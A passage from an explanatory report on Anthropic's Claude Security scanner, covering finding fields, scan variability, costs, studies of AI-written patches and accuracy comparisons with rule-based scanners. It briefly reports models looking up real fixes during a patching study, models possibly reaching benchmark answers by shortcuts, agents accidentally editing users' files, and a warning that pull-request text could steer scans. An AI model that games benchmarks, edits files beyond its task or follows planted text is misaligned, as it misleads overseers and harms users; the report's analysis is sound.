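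Facts from outside the code can also change a rating. In Yan's example, an agent finds an SQL injection vulnerability in an order service and rates both its impact and the likelihood of an attack as high. A human reviewer lowers the likelihood because a firewall blocks SQL injection and the service is for internal use only. The vulnerable line is still there, so the lower rating holds only while the firewall and the network stay as they are. The likelihood of an attack is also separate from confidence in the finding, since the reviewer doesn't dispute that the flaw is real.

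Models tend to rate a vulnerability's severity by the reputation of its type. For example, a model may rate an SQL injection as critical by default and then describe the consequences to match. To prevent this, Yan and Dattani advise making the model answer a set of questions before it gives a rating: who can reach the code, how much of the input an attacker controls, what else has to be true, whether the attacker needs to log in, whether they can change data or only read it, and how many people it would affect.

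Anthropic said in February that Claude would give a confidence rating with each finding, because these flaws often have nuances that are hard to judge from source code alone. Anthropic still listed the rating in August, but it was absent from the hosted product's list of fields by late October and still is. Anthropic appears to have removed it in October's new version. A field headed "Why Claude believes it" now gives the model's reasoning. The plugin's reports still include a confidence rating.

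### The finding a developer would see

The hosted product routinely looks for missing ownership checks. In October, Anthropic gave a web request that returns someone else's order as an example of what the product reports. The shop's finding could look like this, with made-up contents in the fields from the December documentation.

| Field | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Title | Customers can view other customers' orders |
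| Severity | High |
| Category | Broken access control, CWE-639 |
| Location | `shop/views.py`, lines 2–5 |
| Status | Open, found 3 December 2026 |
| Assignee | None yet |
| What Claude found | The order page checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the order belongs to them |
| How to fix | Return an order only if its customer number matches the logged-in customer |
| Evidence | The order page, the invoice page that makes the comparison, and the definition of the orders table, with the branch and commit scanned |
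| How the attack works | A customer opens their own order and changes the number in the link |
| Why Claude believes it | Anyone can open an account, order numbers run in sequence, and no other check appears in the connected repositories |
| History | Created by the baseline scan |

CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of flaw. If the team closes the finding, it can also include fields for how it was resolved and an optional note.

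The field that gives Claude's reasons is the most useful one for a sceptical developer. For example, Claude might write "No other check appears in the connected repositories", which the shop's database administrator could confirm or refute in a minute.

### Why two scans of the same code can differ

A language model produces text one token at a time, usually picking each one partly at random from the likely candidates. A small difference early on can lead an agent to open a different file, which gives it different clues about where to look next. One scan of the shop might compare orders with invoices, while another might focus on the payment code and never make that comparison.

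Anthropic calls the hosted product's scans "stochastic by design", meaning that chance plays a part in them. It argues that an agent that adapts its analysis on each run can find logic flaws that fixed patterns can't. But a flaw found in one scan may be missing from the next even if no one has fixed it, which makes the tool harder to use than a rule-based scanner as an automatic gate on code changes.

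Scanning the same code again helps find more flaws. If each scan had a 60% chance of noticing a particular flaw, and the scans were independent, two would find it 84% of the time and three about 94%. Real scans by one model aren't independent, so a flaw that the model consistently misunderstands may stay hidden no matter how many scans the customer runs. Yan and Dattani say that the first scan usually produces the most findings, and that later ones keep turning up a few even when the code hasn't changed. They suggest scanning until new findings become rare enough for the risk the system poses.

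The plugin also lets users choose how hard it looks:

- **Low** is a quick first look, which skips the map of the architecture when it scans a codebase.
- **Medium** is the default.
- **High** does what medium does and then hunts further through the same code.

In December, findings went through the same independent verification at all three levels. A lower-level scan should therefore miss more flaws but not necessarily report more false ones. In July, however, Nikiforov found that the top level added further checks. Three new verifiers reviewed any finding that had won only two of three votes, and an agent then looked for the strongest reason to reject each finding that remained.

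### First scans, later scans and the bill

The hosted product begins with a deep scan, called the baseline, that takes from several minutes to hours. Later scans follow no fixed schedule. When deciding how much to read, Claude considers the change's risk and complexity, the customer's effort setting, and the time since the last scan. It sometimes repeats the full scan. An activity page shows which kind of scan ran.

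When the plugin's research agents scan a change, they also read the rest of the repository for context, according to Anthropic. This is necessary because a change in one place can make code elsewhere unsafe. Suppose the shop's order and invoice pages both used one function to check ownership, and a programmer deleted the check while tidying up. Both pages would become unsafe although nobody had touched their code.

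If a team dismisses a finding and a later scan reports the same issue, the hosted product matches the two and keeps the finding closed. The team doesn't have to debate it again, but a finding dismissed by mistake stays hidden until someone reopens it.

Each agent that reads a file uses tokens, so the bill grows with the amount of code and the number of agents. Nikiforov estimates that checking every candidate separately costs several times as much as asking a model once. The hosted product's token charges also cover writing the threat model, answering questions in the project's chat and checking fixes. Customers can set a spending limit and see their daily costs. Since the product keeps scanning as code changes, a project that changes often should cost more than a stable one of the same size.

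A plugin scan run in a user's session counts towards that user's ordinary Claude usage. Anthropic suggests saving money by scanning a smaller area, choosing low effort or switching to a cheaper model. A more thorough setting for scans of changes uses more agents, costs several times as much as high effort and reports older flaws along with new ones.

### Data retention and the choice of version

Organisations whose data Anthropic may not keep, a rule called zero data retention, can't use the hosted Claude Security product. Organisations that turn on encryption keys they control themselves also lose access to it.

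Anthropic offers the plugin to customers who need zero data retention, don't want to use its hosted agents, or get Claude through another company's cloud. Its claim that the plugin keeps all code inside the customer's environment is easy to misread. The files stay on the customer's machine, but the model must receive code to analyse it, so whatever the agents read still goes to the company that runs the model.

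These customers give up the hosted product's scans on Mythos. If they run the plugin on one of Anthropic's Fable models, the model's cybersecurity safeguards may flag some of the scan's requests. Claude Code then normally retries those requests on an Opus model, so the scan should still finish. On Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, flagged requests can be refused instead, depending on the customer's setup.

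## How fixes are proposed, checked and approved

The finding describes the flaw in the shop's order page, but somebody still has to write the patch. A good patch removes the flaw, adds no new one and leaves the program's other behaviour unchanged.

These aims can conflict. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example from the programming language PHP, whose `range()` function lists the values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP mistook the empty list for text. A cautious patch could check both endpoints just before PHP treats them as text and reject the call if either isn't text. That stops the crash but also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP should accept by converting `'0'` to a number. PHP's developers instead corrected the condition that had confused the two cases. Both patches pass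 the tests PHP had at the time.

Sometimes a secure patch has to remove a feature. Log4j2, a library that programs use to keep logs, could look up information elsewhere through a system called JNDI. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), a study from Georgia Tech, reports that many AI agents asked to repair a variant of a Log4j2 flaw restricted these lookups to approved protocols. The correct fix was to disable the lookups entirely, even though anyone who relied on them would lose them.

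### From finding to patch

Anthropic documents the process most fully for the plugin. The user picks findings from a report, and an agent drafts a patch for each one in a scratch copy of the repository. A second agent reviews the changed lines for problems they might introduce and runs the project's tests when it can. According to Anthropic, this reviewer must confirm that the patch fixes the finding, introduces no new vulnerability and leaves behaviour otherwise unchanged. If it can't confirm all three, the user gets a short note explaining why instead of a patch.

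Some projects have no tests, and others need a database that isn't on the user's computer. In those cases, the review consists only of reading the code.

Patches that pass go into a folder beside the report, each with an explanation and the command for applying it. Anthropic recommends a separate pull request for each patch so that people can review and test it individually. It also warns that an agent may edit the user's own files by mistake despite the scratch copy, and suggests running `git status` afterwards to list any changed files.

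In the hosted product, a developer clicks "Fix" on a finding, which opens a Claude Code session to repair the flaw. Customers without Claude Code in the cloud copy a prompt into their own Claude Code instead. Mythos finds the flaws, but Anthropic said in August that patching uses whichever models the customer has in Claude Code, so a different model may write the fix. The hosted product's help page doesn't mention a second agent that reviews the patch, so the patch may not get that review.

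### Repairing the order page

The shop's order page needs the comparison that its invoice page already makes:

```
cursor.execute(
    "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s AND customer_id = %s",
    [order_id, request.user.customer_id])
```

A customer who changes the number in the link now gets an empty page.

Now suppose the shop also has a page for printing receipts:

```
@login_required
def print_receipt(request):
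    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", [request.GET["id"]])
    return render(request, "receipt.html", {"orders": cursor.fetchall()})
```

The patch correctly fixes the order page, but it is a bad repair for the shop because any customer can still read any order by changing the number in the receipt link. It could easily pass review, since the reviewer only has to confirm that the patch fixes its one finding, which covered only the order page. It would also pass a test that logs in as one customer and requests another's order page.

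A better patch would have both pages fetch orders through one function that checks ownership. But that changes more code, which could break other features. For example, if the warehouse tool started using the same function, staff would see no orders, because they don't own any.

Patches to real software also miss second routes to a flaw. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, which runs code written in Ruby. Its compiler sometimes failed to pack a function's arguments together, and another part of the program crashed when it tried to unpack them. An AI agent added a check at the point of the crash. This protected one operation on text, but a similar operation on lists still read memory it shouldn't have. The developers had corrected the compiler instead, which protected both operations.

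*P2Patch* (2026) tested AI-written patches by attacking the patched programs again. In 41% of runs, a patch blocked the original exploit but later failed against a different exploit for the same flaw.

### How often AI-written patches are right

The most contentious evidence comes from the password-manager company 1Password. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Google Chrome. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, probably too recently for the models to have learned the real fixes. The researchers chose difficult cases, in which the real fix had changed several files, functions or paths through the code.

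Each model wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, 20 for every combination of nine prompts and three ways of working. In one, the model had a single attempt; in another, it could retry with the help of a checking program; and in the third, it explored freely. Some prompts contained wrong information about the flaw or how to fix it. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model had looked for the real fix, which left 6,080.

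1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) counted a patch as a success if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and made no erroneous change to the application's behaviour. Overall, 26.0% of patches succeeded. Another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

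With carefully checked, correct guidance, the success rate was 31%. With incorrect guidance about the cause or the repair, it was 15%.

Patches that closed the flaw were often still fragile. More than a third of them blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. For example, a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, let attackers have their own text evaluated as code. Both models often neutralised selected characters in the input instead of replacing the evaluator with a restricted one, which was the proper repair.

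The grading is a weak point because the two models under test did it themselves. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, notes the paper's admission that these grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. At least some of the errors made the models look better. 248 of the AI patches repeated a mistake in the Linux developers' first fix, and the graders caught it in 24.

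Other objections point the opposite way. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, summarises a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing. Of the 3,067 patches the firm considered, it found that 86% blocked the exploit supplied with the task, though it acknowledges that blocking one exploit isn't a full repair. Trail of Bits has a stake in the argument because, as Hussain (2026) points out in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, it was OpenAI's partner in a patching project that the 1Password paper criticises. Hussain, who once worked at Trail of Bits, also criticises the paper, listing arithmetic errors and missing citations.

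The 26% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a security team should expect, because the average includes prompts that were deliberately wrong. The 31% figure is closer, but only for hard flaws. The drop to 15% is probably the most useful result for users of Claude Security, because its patching model takes its guidance from the finding. If the cause given in the finding is wrong, the patch will probably address the wrong cause, and a reviewer that relies on the same finding may miss the error.

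Success rates are higher in studies of more varied flaws. Le and Shi's team at Northwestern University collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects and judged AI patches partly by whether they passed the tests that each project's developers had added with their own fix. All three models below had instructions for building and testing the software.

| Model | Stopped the known exploit | Passed the project's existing tests | Passed the tests added with the real fix |
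|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 78% | 97% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 95% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 95% | 61% |

The third column shows that nearly every patch passes the project's existing tests, so a review that relies on them would reject few bad patches. The tests in the last column may be too strict, since a patch can fail them and still be secure, as the cautious PHP patch does.

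Shen and colleagues got a similar result from 213 tasks. They chose flaws whose real fix was outside the functions named in the crash report, and altered the code so that models couldn't repeat memorised fixes. The best three of 11 agents stopped over 97% of the original crashes but properly solved only 57–59% of the tasks. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks.

Team Atlanta reviewed 630 patches by hand, all for crashes from a US government contest in automated security. The best agents of February 2026 correctly fixed about 71% of the flaws, up from 52% for an agent tested on the same flaws in 2025. Depending on the agent, 20–40% of the patches that had passed every automatic check were still wrong. Most often, the faulty patch changed what the program normally did, for example by adding a safety check that made a function stop before finishing its work.

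Automated checks can do better than this. In *Vul4Py* (2026), a study of Python programs, 104 AI patches passed both an exploit test and the project's functional tests, and human reviewers judged 98 of them correct. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) found that models did best on flaws with one standard repair, such as separating an SQL command from its data, and often fixed them every time or nearly every time. The study only checked for the expected pattern in the code, which is an easy test, but it suits standard repairs like the one for the shop's SQL injection. The missing ownership check needs an equally short repair but is harder to fix, because someone has to find every page that needs it.

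People also get patches wrong. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) describes the first patch for CVE-2018-7191, which added a check on device names but created a new vulnerability that a later patch had to remove. The AI success rates above were not reported alongside human rates for the same tasks, so they don't show whether a company's own programmers would do better. The rates also come from models older than the best available in December.

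### What human approval guarantees

When Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, it promised that "Nothing is applied without human approval" and that developers would "always make the call". The scanner suggests patches to a customer's code, but they take effect only if a person chooses to apply them. Plugin users can type one sentence asking Claude to apply a patch and open a pull request.

The promise of human approval doesn't mean that the person approving a fix has read the patch, understood the code or tested the result. A second person doesn't have to agree either, although a company can set its repositories to require that before a merge. Anthropic also warns plugin users about accidental edits to local files, which the promise can't rule out.

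A hurried reviewer could easily approve the incomplete patch for the shop. It adds one condition, which matches the invoice page and makes the change described in the finding. To discover the receipt page, the reviewer would have to search the code for every other place that reads orders. Wheeler quotes the 1Password researchers' argument that judging a patch with confidence often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one.

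Customers also have reasons to hurry. In April Anthropic called the time from scan to fix "the metric that matters" and reported that several teams had scanned code and applied a patch in one sitting. One customer's head of security spoke of closing vulnerabilities "in minutes, not days". That speed may be fine for a standard SQL fix, but it leaves little time to check for another way to reach the same data.

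Anthropic's advice is more cautious than its marketing. It told 1Password that writing patches had outpaced checking them, that checks should run the code as well as read it, and that experts in the software should remain the final reviewers for now. Anthropic has also found that fixes to open-source software are delayed because people must first triage and report the flaws its models find. An AI patch attempt in the 1Password study cost between $2 and $3, excluding the work of confirming that the patch was correct.

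### Tracking a fix

After someone changes the code that a finding points to, the hosted product rechecks the finding and marks it fixed if the check confirms the repair. The team can also mark it fixed by hand, which may be necessary if the repair is outside the connected repositories, such as a database setting that hides other customers' rows.

If the flaw returns and a later scan detects it, it normally appears as a new finding. The old finding stays marked as fixed unless someone reopens it, according to Anthropic's December help page. This differs from reports in October that the old finding would reopen. The team may therefore have to look up the earlier finding to learn who fixed the flaw last time and how.

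A finding marked fixed may also cover only part of the problem. If the shop merges the one-line patch, Claude can correctly close the order page's finding while the receipt page still shows customers each other's orders. The receipt page needs a separate finding, and whether the next scan produces one depends partly on chance.

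## How accurate AI scanning is, and how it compares with rule-based scanners

The chance that another scan would find the flaw in the shop's receipt page depends on the scanner's recall, one of two standard measures of accuracy. Recall is the share of the flaws in the code that the scanner finds. The other measure, precision, is the share of the scanner's findings that are real flaws.

Suppose the shop's code contains ten flaws. A scanner reports eight findings, and six of them correctly identify different flaws. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Either number is easy to raise on its own. A scanner that flagged every line would have perfect recall but very poor precision, while one that reported only a single obvious flaw would have perfect precision but a recall of 10%.

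Testers therefore often combine the two in a score called F1, as in the benchmark that Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) describes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The shop's scanner would score about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers, so a scanner can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them.

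To measure precision, people check the findings, or a random sample of them, and count how many are real. This takes work but can be done on any code. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on the total number of flaws in a program, including any that nobody has found.

Testers get round this by scanning code whose flaws they already know, such as an old version of a program or an application that experts have searched and labelled. This measures recall only against the list of known flaws. A scanner may even lose marks for finding a real flaw that isn't on the list. Old flaws cause another problem in testing AI models, whose training data may include descriptions of them.

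### The 500 flaws and the Firefox search

Anthropic's total of over 500 vulnerabilities came from the February experiment in which Opus 4.6 worked on a virtual machine with ordinary tools. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that a member of Anthropic's team or an outside researcher had validated each flaw. The total should therefore contain few false positives, but we can't calculate the model's precision from it because it excludes any candidates the reviewers rejected.

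Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws in Open-Source Software* reports that the work emphasised memory corruption, in which a program damages data by writing to memory it shouldn't touch. This mostly affects software written in C and C++. Such errors are fairly easy to confirm, because a tester can build the program with extra checks that stop it as soon as it misuses memory. Those checks would never detect the shop's failure to verify ownership, so the 500 flaws are weak evidence of how well Claude finds broken access control.

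Anthropic compared the model's methods to a human researcher's. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities* quotes its description of three methods: learning from past fixes, spotting patterns that tend to cause problems, and understanding a piece of logic well enough to know what would break it. Anthropic published an example of each method.

Claude found a flaw in Ghostscript, which processes PDF and PostScript documents, by studying past fixes. Fuzzing and reading the code had turned up nothing, so Claude went through the project's history of changes. The flaw it found could crash the program, and it then checked whether a similar mistake existed elsewhere.

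For OpenSC, which handles data from smart cards, the model searched for functions known to cause problems. Blueinfy's *Offensive AI Is Here* (2026) also describes this approach. The model found a buffer overflow, meaning the program could write more data to a block of memory than it could hold. The early scanner Flawfinder also starts from a list of risky functions, but Claude can then read the surrounding code and judge whether a particular call is safe.

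The flaw in CGIF, a library for writing GIF images, was another buffer overflow. Tech Newsday's *Claude 4.6 exposes 500+ high-severity security flaws in open-source code* reports that Claude found it by understanding how LZW, the compression method in GIF files, works. Claude also wrote a demonstration that the flaw was real. This is the most impressive of the three cases, because a list of dangerous functions would hardly help find such a flaw.

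Outsiders could confirm these three. On 20 February, the day of the launch, a message archived by Openwall (2026) matched each flaw to its apparent fix in the project's public code. CGIF had already released a version with its fix, but Ghostscript had not. Most of the other flaws were harder for outsiders to check because Anthropic was still reporting them to maintainers.

Firefox was a more demanding test, and this time the software's own developers rated the results. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic first asked Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox flaws. It reproduced a high percentage, but the researchers couldn't rule out that some were in its training data. They then had it search the current version for unreported flaws.

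After twenty minutes, Claude reported a memory flaw in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed it. By the time they had submitted it to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program.

The search took two weeks and covered nearly 6,000 files. It found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

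Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports in total. The resulting precision of 22/112, or 20%, mainly reflects what Mozilla asked for, which was all the crashes in bulk, including those that might have nothing to do with security. It is a poor measure of how often Claude was wrong, because a crash that no attacker can use is still a bug, and Mozilla fixed most of the reported issues in the next release.

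### How many findings are real

The clearest published check of precision, from October 2026, tested an early version of OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for open-source projects, rather than Claude Security itself. Professional penetration testers, who attack systems with the owners' permission, assessed 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical across 48 projects.

*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 findings met Anthropic's standard for disclosing a flaw to maintainers, 11 were real but duplicated a known issue or another finding, and one was false.

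The precision depends on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success | Findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Any real flaw, even if it is a duplicate or already known | 96 of 97 | 99% |
| A flaw that meets the disclosure standard | 85 of 97 | 88% |

The 99% figure means that the scanner hardly ever invented a flaw. The 88% figure is closer to a maintainer's experience, because somebody has to read a duplicate before recognising it as one. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 88% figure is wide, from about 80% to 93%.

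Both figures are very good, but Anthropic was reporting on its own scanner, and the sample left out findings with lower ratings. The projects were also open-source, so the model could read most of the relevant information. A company's internal software may depend more on facts that aren't in the code, as it did for the team with the 40% false-positive rate.

According to Techzine, Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with Mythos Preview. The company described the false-positive rate as better than that of human testers but gave no figure for that rate.

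#### Inflated severity

The results are much worse if the severity rating must also be right. In an earlier check of 1,752 Mythos findings rated high or critical, reviewers judged 90.6% valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Nearly a third of the valid findings were therefore less serious than the model had rated them.

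Maintainers have disagreed with the ratings too. Mythos rated a flaw in the storage software MinIO as Critical. An outside security firm rated it High, and MinIO settled on Medium because an attacker would already need one of the system's most powerful credentials and could then only read data. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* discusses 27 findings, including this one. Fourteen had the wrong severity, and 13 of those were rated too high.

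Anthropic has acknowledged that OSS Scanner's reports can overstate severity or misunderstand a project's security assumptions. A team that works through findings in order of the model's severity ratings will therefore handle some less serious findings before more serious ones, even if every finding is real.

*Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the share of Mythos and other Claude findings that reviewers had confirmed as valid had risen to 94.2% by November. This figure is more comparable to the 99% figure than to the 88% one, because Anthropic (2026) counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as true positives.

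#### Why a million vulnerabilities is not an accuracy figure

Anthropic reported that customers had found over a million vulnerabilities but gave no false-positive rate, so precision can't be calculated from the count. A million confirmed flaws could have come from 1.1 million findings or from seven million. Recall can't be calculated either, because nobody knows how many flaws the customers' code contained.

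### How many flaws it misses

Anthropic's main evidence that language models have improved at finding flaws is a benchmark called CyberGym. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects. In its main task, an agent receives the code as it was before each fix, along with a written description of the flaw's type, cause and rough location. Because this description is a large hint, the results are not a true measure of recall.

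The agent then has to write an input that triggers the flaw. It can run the program, see what happens and try again. The agent succeeds only if its input crashes the old version but not the fixed one, which shows that it triggered the right flaw.

CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw that someone else has found, which is still difficult. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts took about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports. In their own tests, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 17.9% of the tasks, and GPT-5 reached 22.0% when it was allowed extra reasoning. The rise to over 85% is a large improvement, and it is relevant to Claude Security because a verifier that can reproduce a flaw can also confirm a finding.

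A customer's scan comes without a description of what to look for, though, and CyberGym's main score doesn't measure how often a model would notice a flaw unaided. It also doesn't measure how many false findings the model would report, because failed attempts carry no penalty.

The choice of flaws is another limitation. They all affect memory safety, mostly in C and C++ programs, and come from Google's automated fuzzing service. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can find a missing permission check in a Python web application. The training data of newer models may also include some of the fixes, since the flaws became public between 2017 and April 2025. Wang and colleagues found no strong effect from this, but they tested models from 2025.

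CyberGym also has a harder setting that omits the vulnerability description, making the task closer to scanning. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark from several of the same researchers, tests whether agents can discover, demonstrate and patch a flaw. It uses 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

Mozilla's work on Firefox gives a rougher but more realistic idea of recall. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. Most of the 271 were probably already there during the first search, since the versions are only two apart. If so, Opus 4.6 missed the great majority of the flaws present at the time. Some may have been in parts of the browser it never read, and Mozilla may have put more effort into the later search.

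The 22 flaws were real, but they were a small part of the flaws present. This suggests that a clean report from an AI scanner is much weaker evidence that code is secure than a finding is that code has a flaw.

### Tests on the same code

Testers can compare AI with rule-based scanners directly only if they run both on the same code and score them the same way. Most published tests come from companies that sell scanners, and the older tests used models that are now badly out of date.

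In September 2025, Semgrep, which makes a rule-based scanner, published *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*. Semgrep's researchers had Claude Code (with Sonnet 4) and OpenAI's Codex (with o4-mini) search 11 large open-source Python web applications for vulnerabilities, and reviewed more than 400 findings.

Claude Code found 46 real vulnerabilities with a precision of 14%, so a developer would have to read about seven findings to reach one real flaw. Codex found 21 with a precision of 18%. Claude Code did well on insecure direct object references, the type of flaw on the shop's order page.

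The agents were also inconsistent. Three runs on one application, with an identical prompt, produced 3, 6 and 11 findings.

These numbers are out of date because they come from a plain agent with a 2025 model. Claude Security uses a stronger model and adds a threat model and separate verification. The rise from 14% to 88% or 99% in October 2026 is too large to dismiss, but the tests used different software and different kinds of flaw, so it's impossible to say how much came from better models.

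Semgrep's follow-up, *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?*, found that models did badly at detecting missing ownership checks when the permission logic was spread over several files, or when a framework applied it automatically with no visible check on the page. In the shop's case, a model might report the order page even though code that runs before every page already checks that the order belongs to the customer. The Claude Security plugin later assigned a verifier to look for such defences.

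#### Newer models

A more recent test, *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities*, scored 24 scanners by their recall on 26 Python applications. Hasan, who ran the test, is a developer whose team also makes a scanner. Several of the models tested are newer than the one Anthropic used in February.

| Scanner | Share of labelled flaws found |
|---|---|
| Kolega Enterprise | 95% |
| GPT-5.5, as an agent | 58% |
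| GLM-5.1, as an agent | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, as an agent | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, as an agent | 52% |
| Semgrep | 19% |
| Snyk | 17% |
| SonarQube | 6% |

The 95% figure deserves the most suspicion because, as Hasan discloses, his team built the benchmark and entered its own scanner, which appears to be Kolega's. A company that builds both can easily tune one to the other unintentionally. The benchmark is open-source, so competitors can rerun it.

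The gap between the general models and the established scanners is more informative, since Hasan's team presumably had less reason to favour Claude or GPT. On these applications, Claude Opus 4.8 found nearly three times as many of the labelled flaws as Semgrep but still missed almost half of them.

This ranking covers only recall, so it doesn't show which scanner would waste the least of a team's time on false alarms. Recall also depends on the flaws in the test and the edition of the scanner. A rule-based scanner without custom rules will do badly on a test with many missing permission checks, even if it detects injection well. Semgrep's free version doesn't follow data between functions.

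Academic researchers have tried to make the comparison fairer. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compares Claude Code, Codex and specialised AI tools with rule-based scanners on C, C++ and Java code. It ran CodeQL and Semgrep only on types of flaw that the AI tools also covered, and Semgrep only where suitable rules existed. This avoids penalising a scanner for missing flaws it has no rules to detect, but it also leaves out some of the flaws for which a company would buy an AI scanner, so the comparison doesn't show the full gain from adding one.

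An earlier study, *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025), compared CodeQL, SonarQube and Snyk Code with GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The developers of those three language models have since replaced them with newer ones, so the study's scores are also out of date.

#### Rules to find the pages, a model to judge them

Semgrep now also sells Semgrep Multimodal, which combines the two methods. Conventional analysis first lists the program's endpoints, the addresses where it accepts requests, such as the shop's `/order`. The model then checks whether an attacker could exploit each one.

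Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports that this combination found 3.5 times as many real flaws as a carefully written prompt alone, with similar precision and at a lower cost per real finding. Semgrep's explanation is that models working alone miss up to 90% of endpoints. This is plausible, since a model can't detect a missing check in code it never processes. But Semgrep compared its product with a prompt, which is a weaker baseline than a full AI scanner that makes an inventory of the code and divides it among agents.

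Another Semgrep test from June suggests that the software directing a model can matter as much as the model itself. *We have Mythos at Home* reports F1 scores for finding insecure direct object references, using the same applications, prompt and scoring but varying the model and the software that directed it. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored higher than Claude Code.

The result spread widely, and in July Semgrep audited its own benchmark to see whether GLM had reached the answers by reasoning or by a shortcut. Any such score could reflect shortcuts. For example, a model that flags every page with a number in its link could pick out the order page without checking who owns the order.

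GitHub has used a model to triage alerts from CodeQL, its rule-based scanner. In *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, the company attributes part of its success to strict instructions, which let people verify each stage. It expected models to invent more findings when it let them search for flaws themselves. Researchers are also studying this kind of filtering. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), for example, compares how well different AI agents remove false positives.

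### Which scanner suits which job

The two kinds of scanner have different strengths in daily use:

| | Rule-based scanner | AI scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Types of flaw | Known dangerous patterns, and untrusted data that reaches an operation named in a rule | Missing permission checks, faulty business logic, and flaws that depend on how distant parts of a program fit together |
| Repeatability | The same version, rules and code should give the same findings | Two scans of the same code can give different findings |
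| Cost | Several good tools are free, but staff have to write custom rules and dismiss false positives | Each scan uses tokens, and staff still have to check the findings |
| Speed | Fast enough to run on every change | Minutes to hours for a full scan, less for a small change |
| Blocking a merge | Well suited, because a programmer can reproduce the result | Possible, but a repeat scan may disagree |

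The evidence in the table is weakest for business logic flaws. Benchmarks contain few of them, so much of the support comes from customers. For example, Pogorelec reported in October that the director of security at Vanta, a compliance software company, said Claude Security had found several logic flaws that none of the company's other tools had caught. This account comes from a satisfied customer in a product announcement, not from a controlled test, but it fits the known limits of rule-based scanners.

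Costs are also hard to compare by the price of a scan alone, because staff have to review the findings. If an AI scan cost $300 and found three real flaws, each flaw would have cost $100 to find, not counting staff time. A free scanner could easily cost more if a programmer needed two days to sort through its findings.

Using an AI scanner to decide whether code can be merged has problems besides varying results. Anthropic warns companies to run the plugin's automatic pull-request scans only where they trust everyone who can change the code, because anyone who adds text to the proposed change could steer the scan. A pull request from outside the repository fails by default, and one from Dependabot, a service that updates outside libraries, passes without a scan.

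Most teams could sensibly let a rule-based scanner block merges and use AI scans to find what the rules miss. The AI scans could still post comments on each change, and a person could decide whether a serious finding should delay the release.

Anthropic states in its documentation that the plugin doesn't replace a company's existing security tools, and advises running it alongside static analysis, dependency scanning and code review. This advice is more credible because it goes against Anthropic's commercial interest in selling a complete replacement.

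The plugin can also check findings from another scanner, such as CodeQL. Claude examines each finding against the code and marks the ones it rejects. In the shop, this could filter out the false positives caused by `clean_id`, the safeguard that the rules didn't recognise. Anthropic advises people to review the rejected findings themselves, because Claude is more likely to reject a real flaw if the other scanner described it only briefly.

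## How far cybersecurity shares fell, and what happened next

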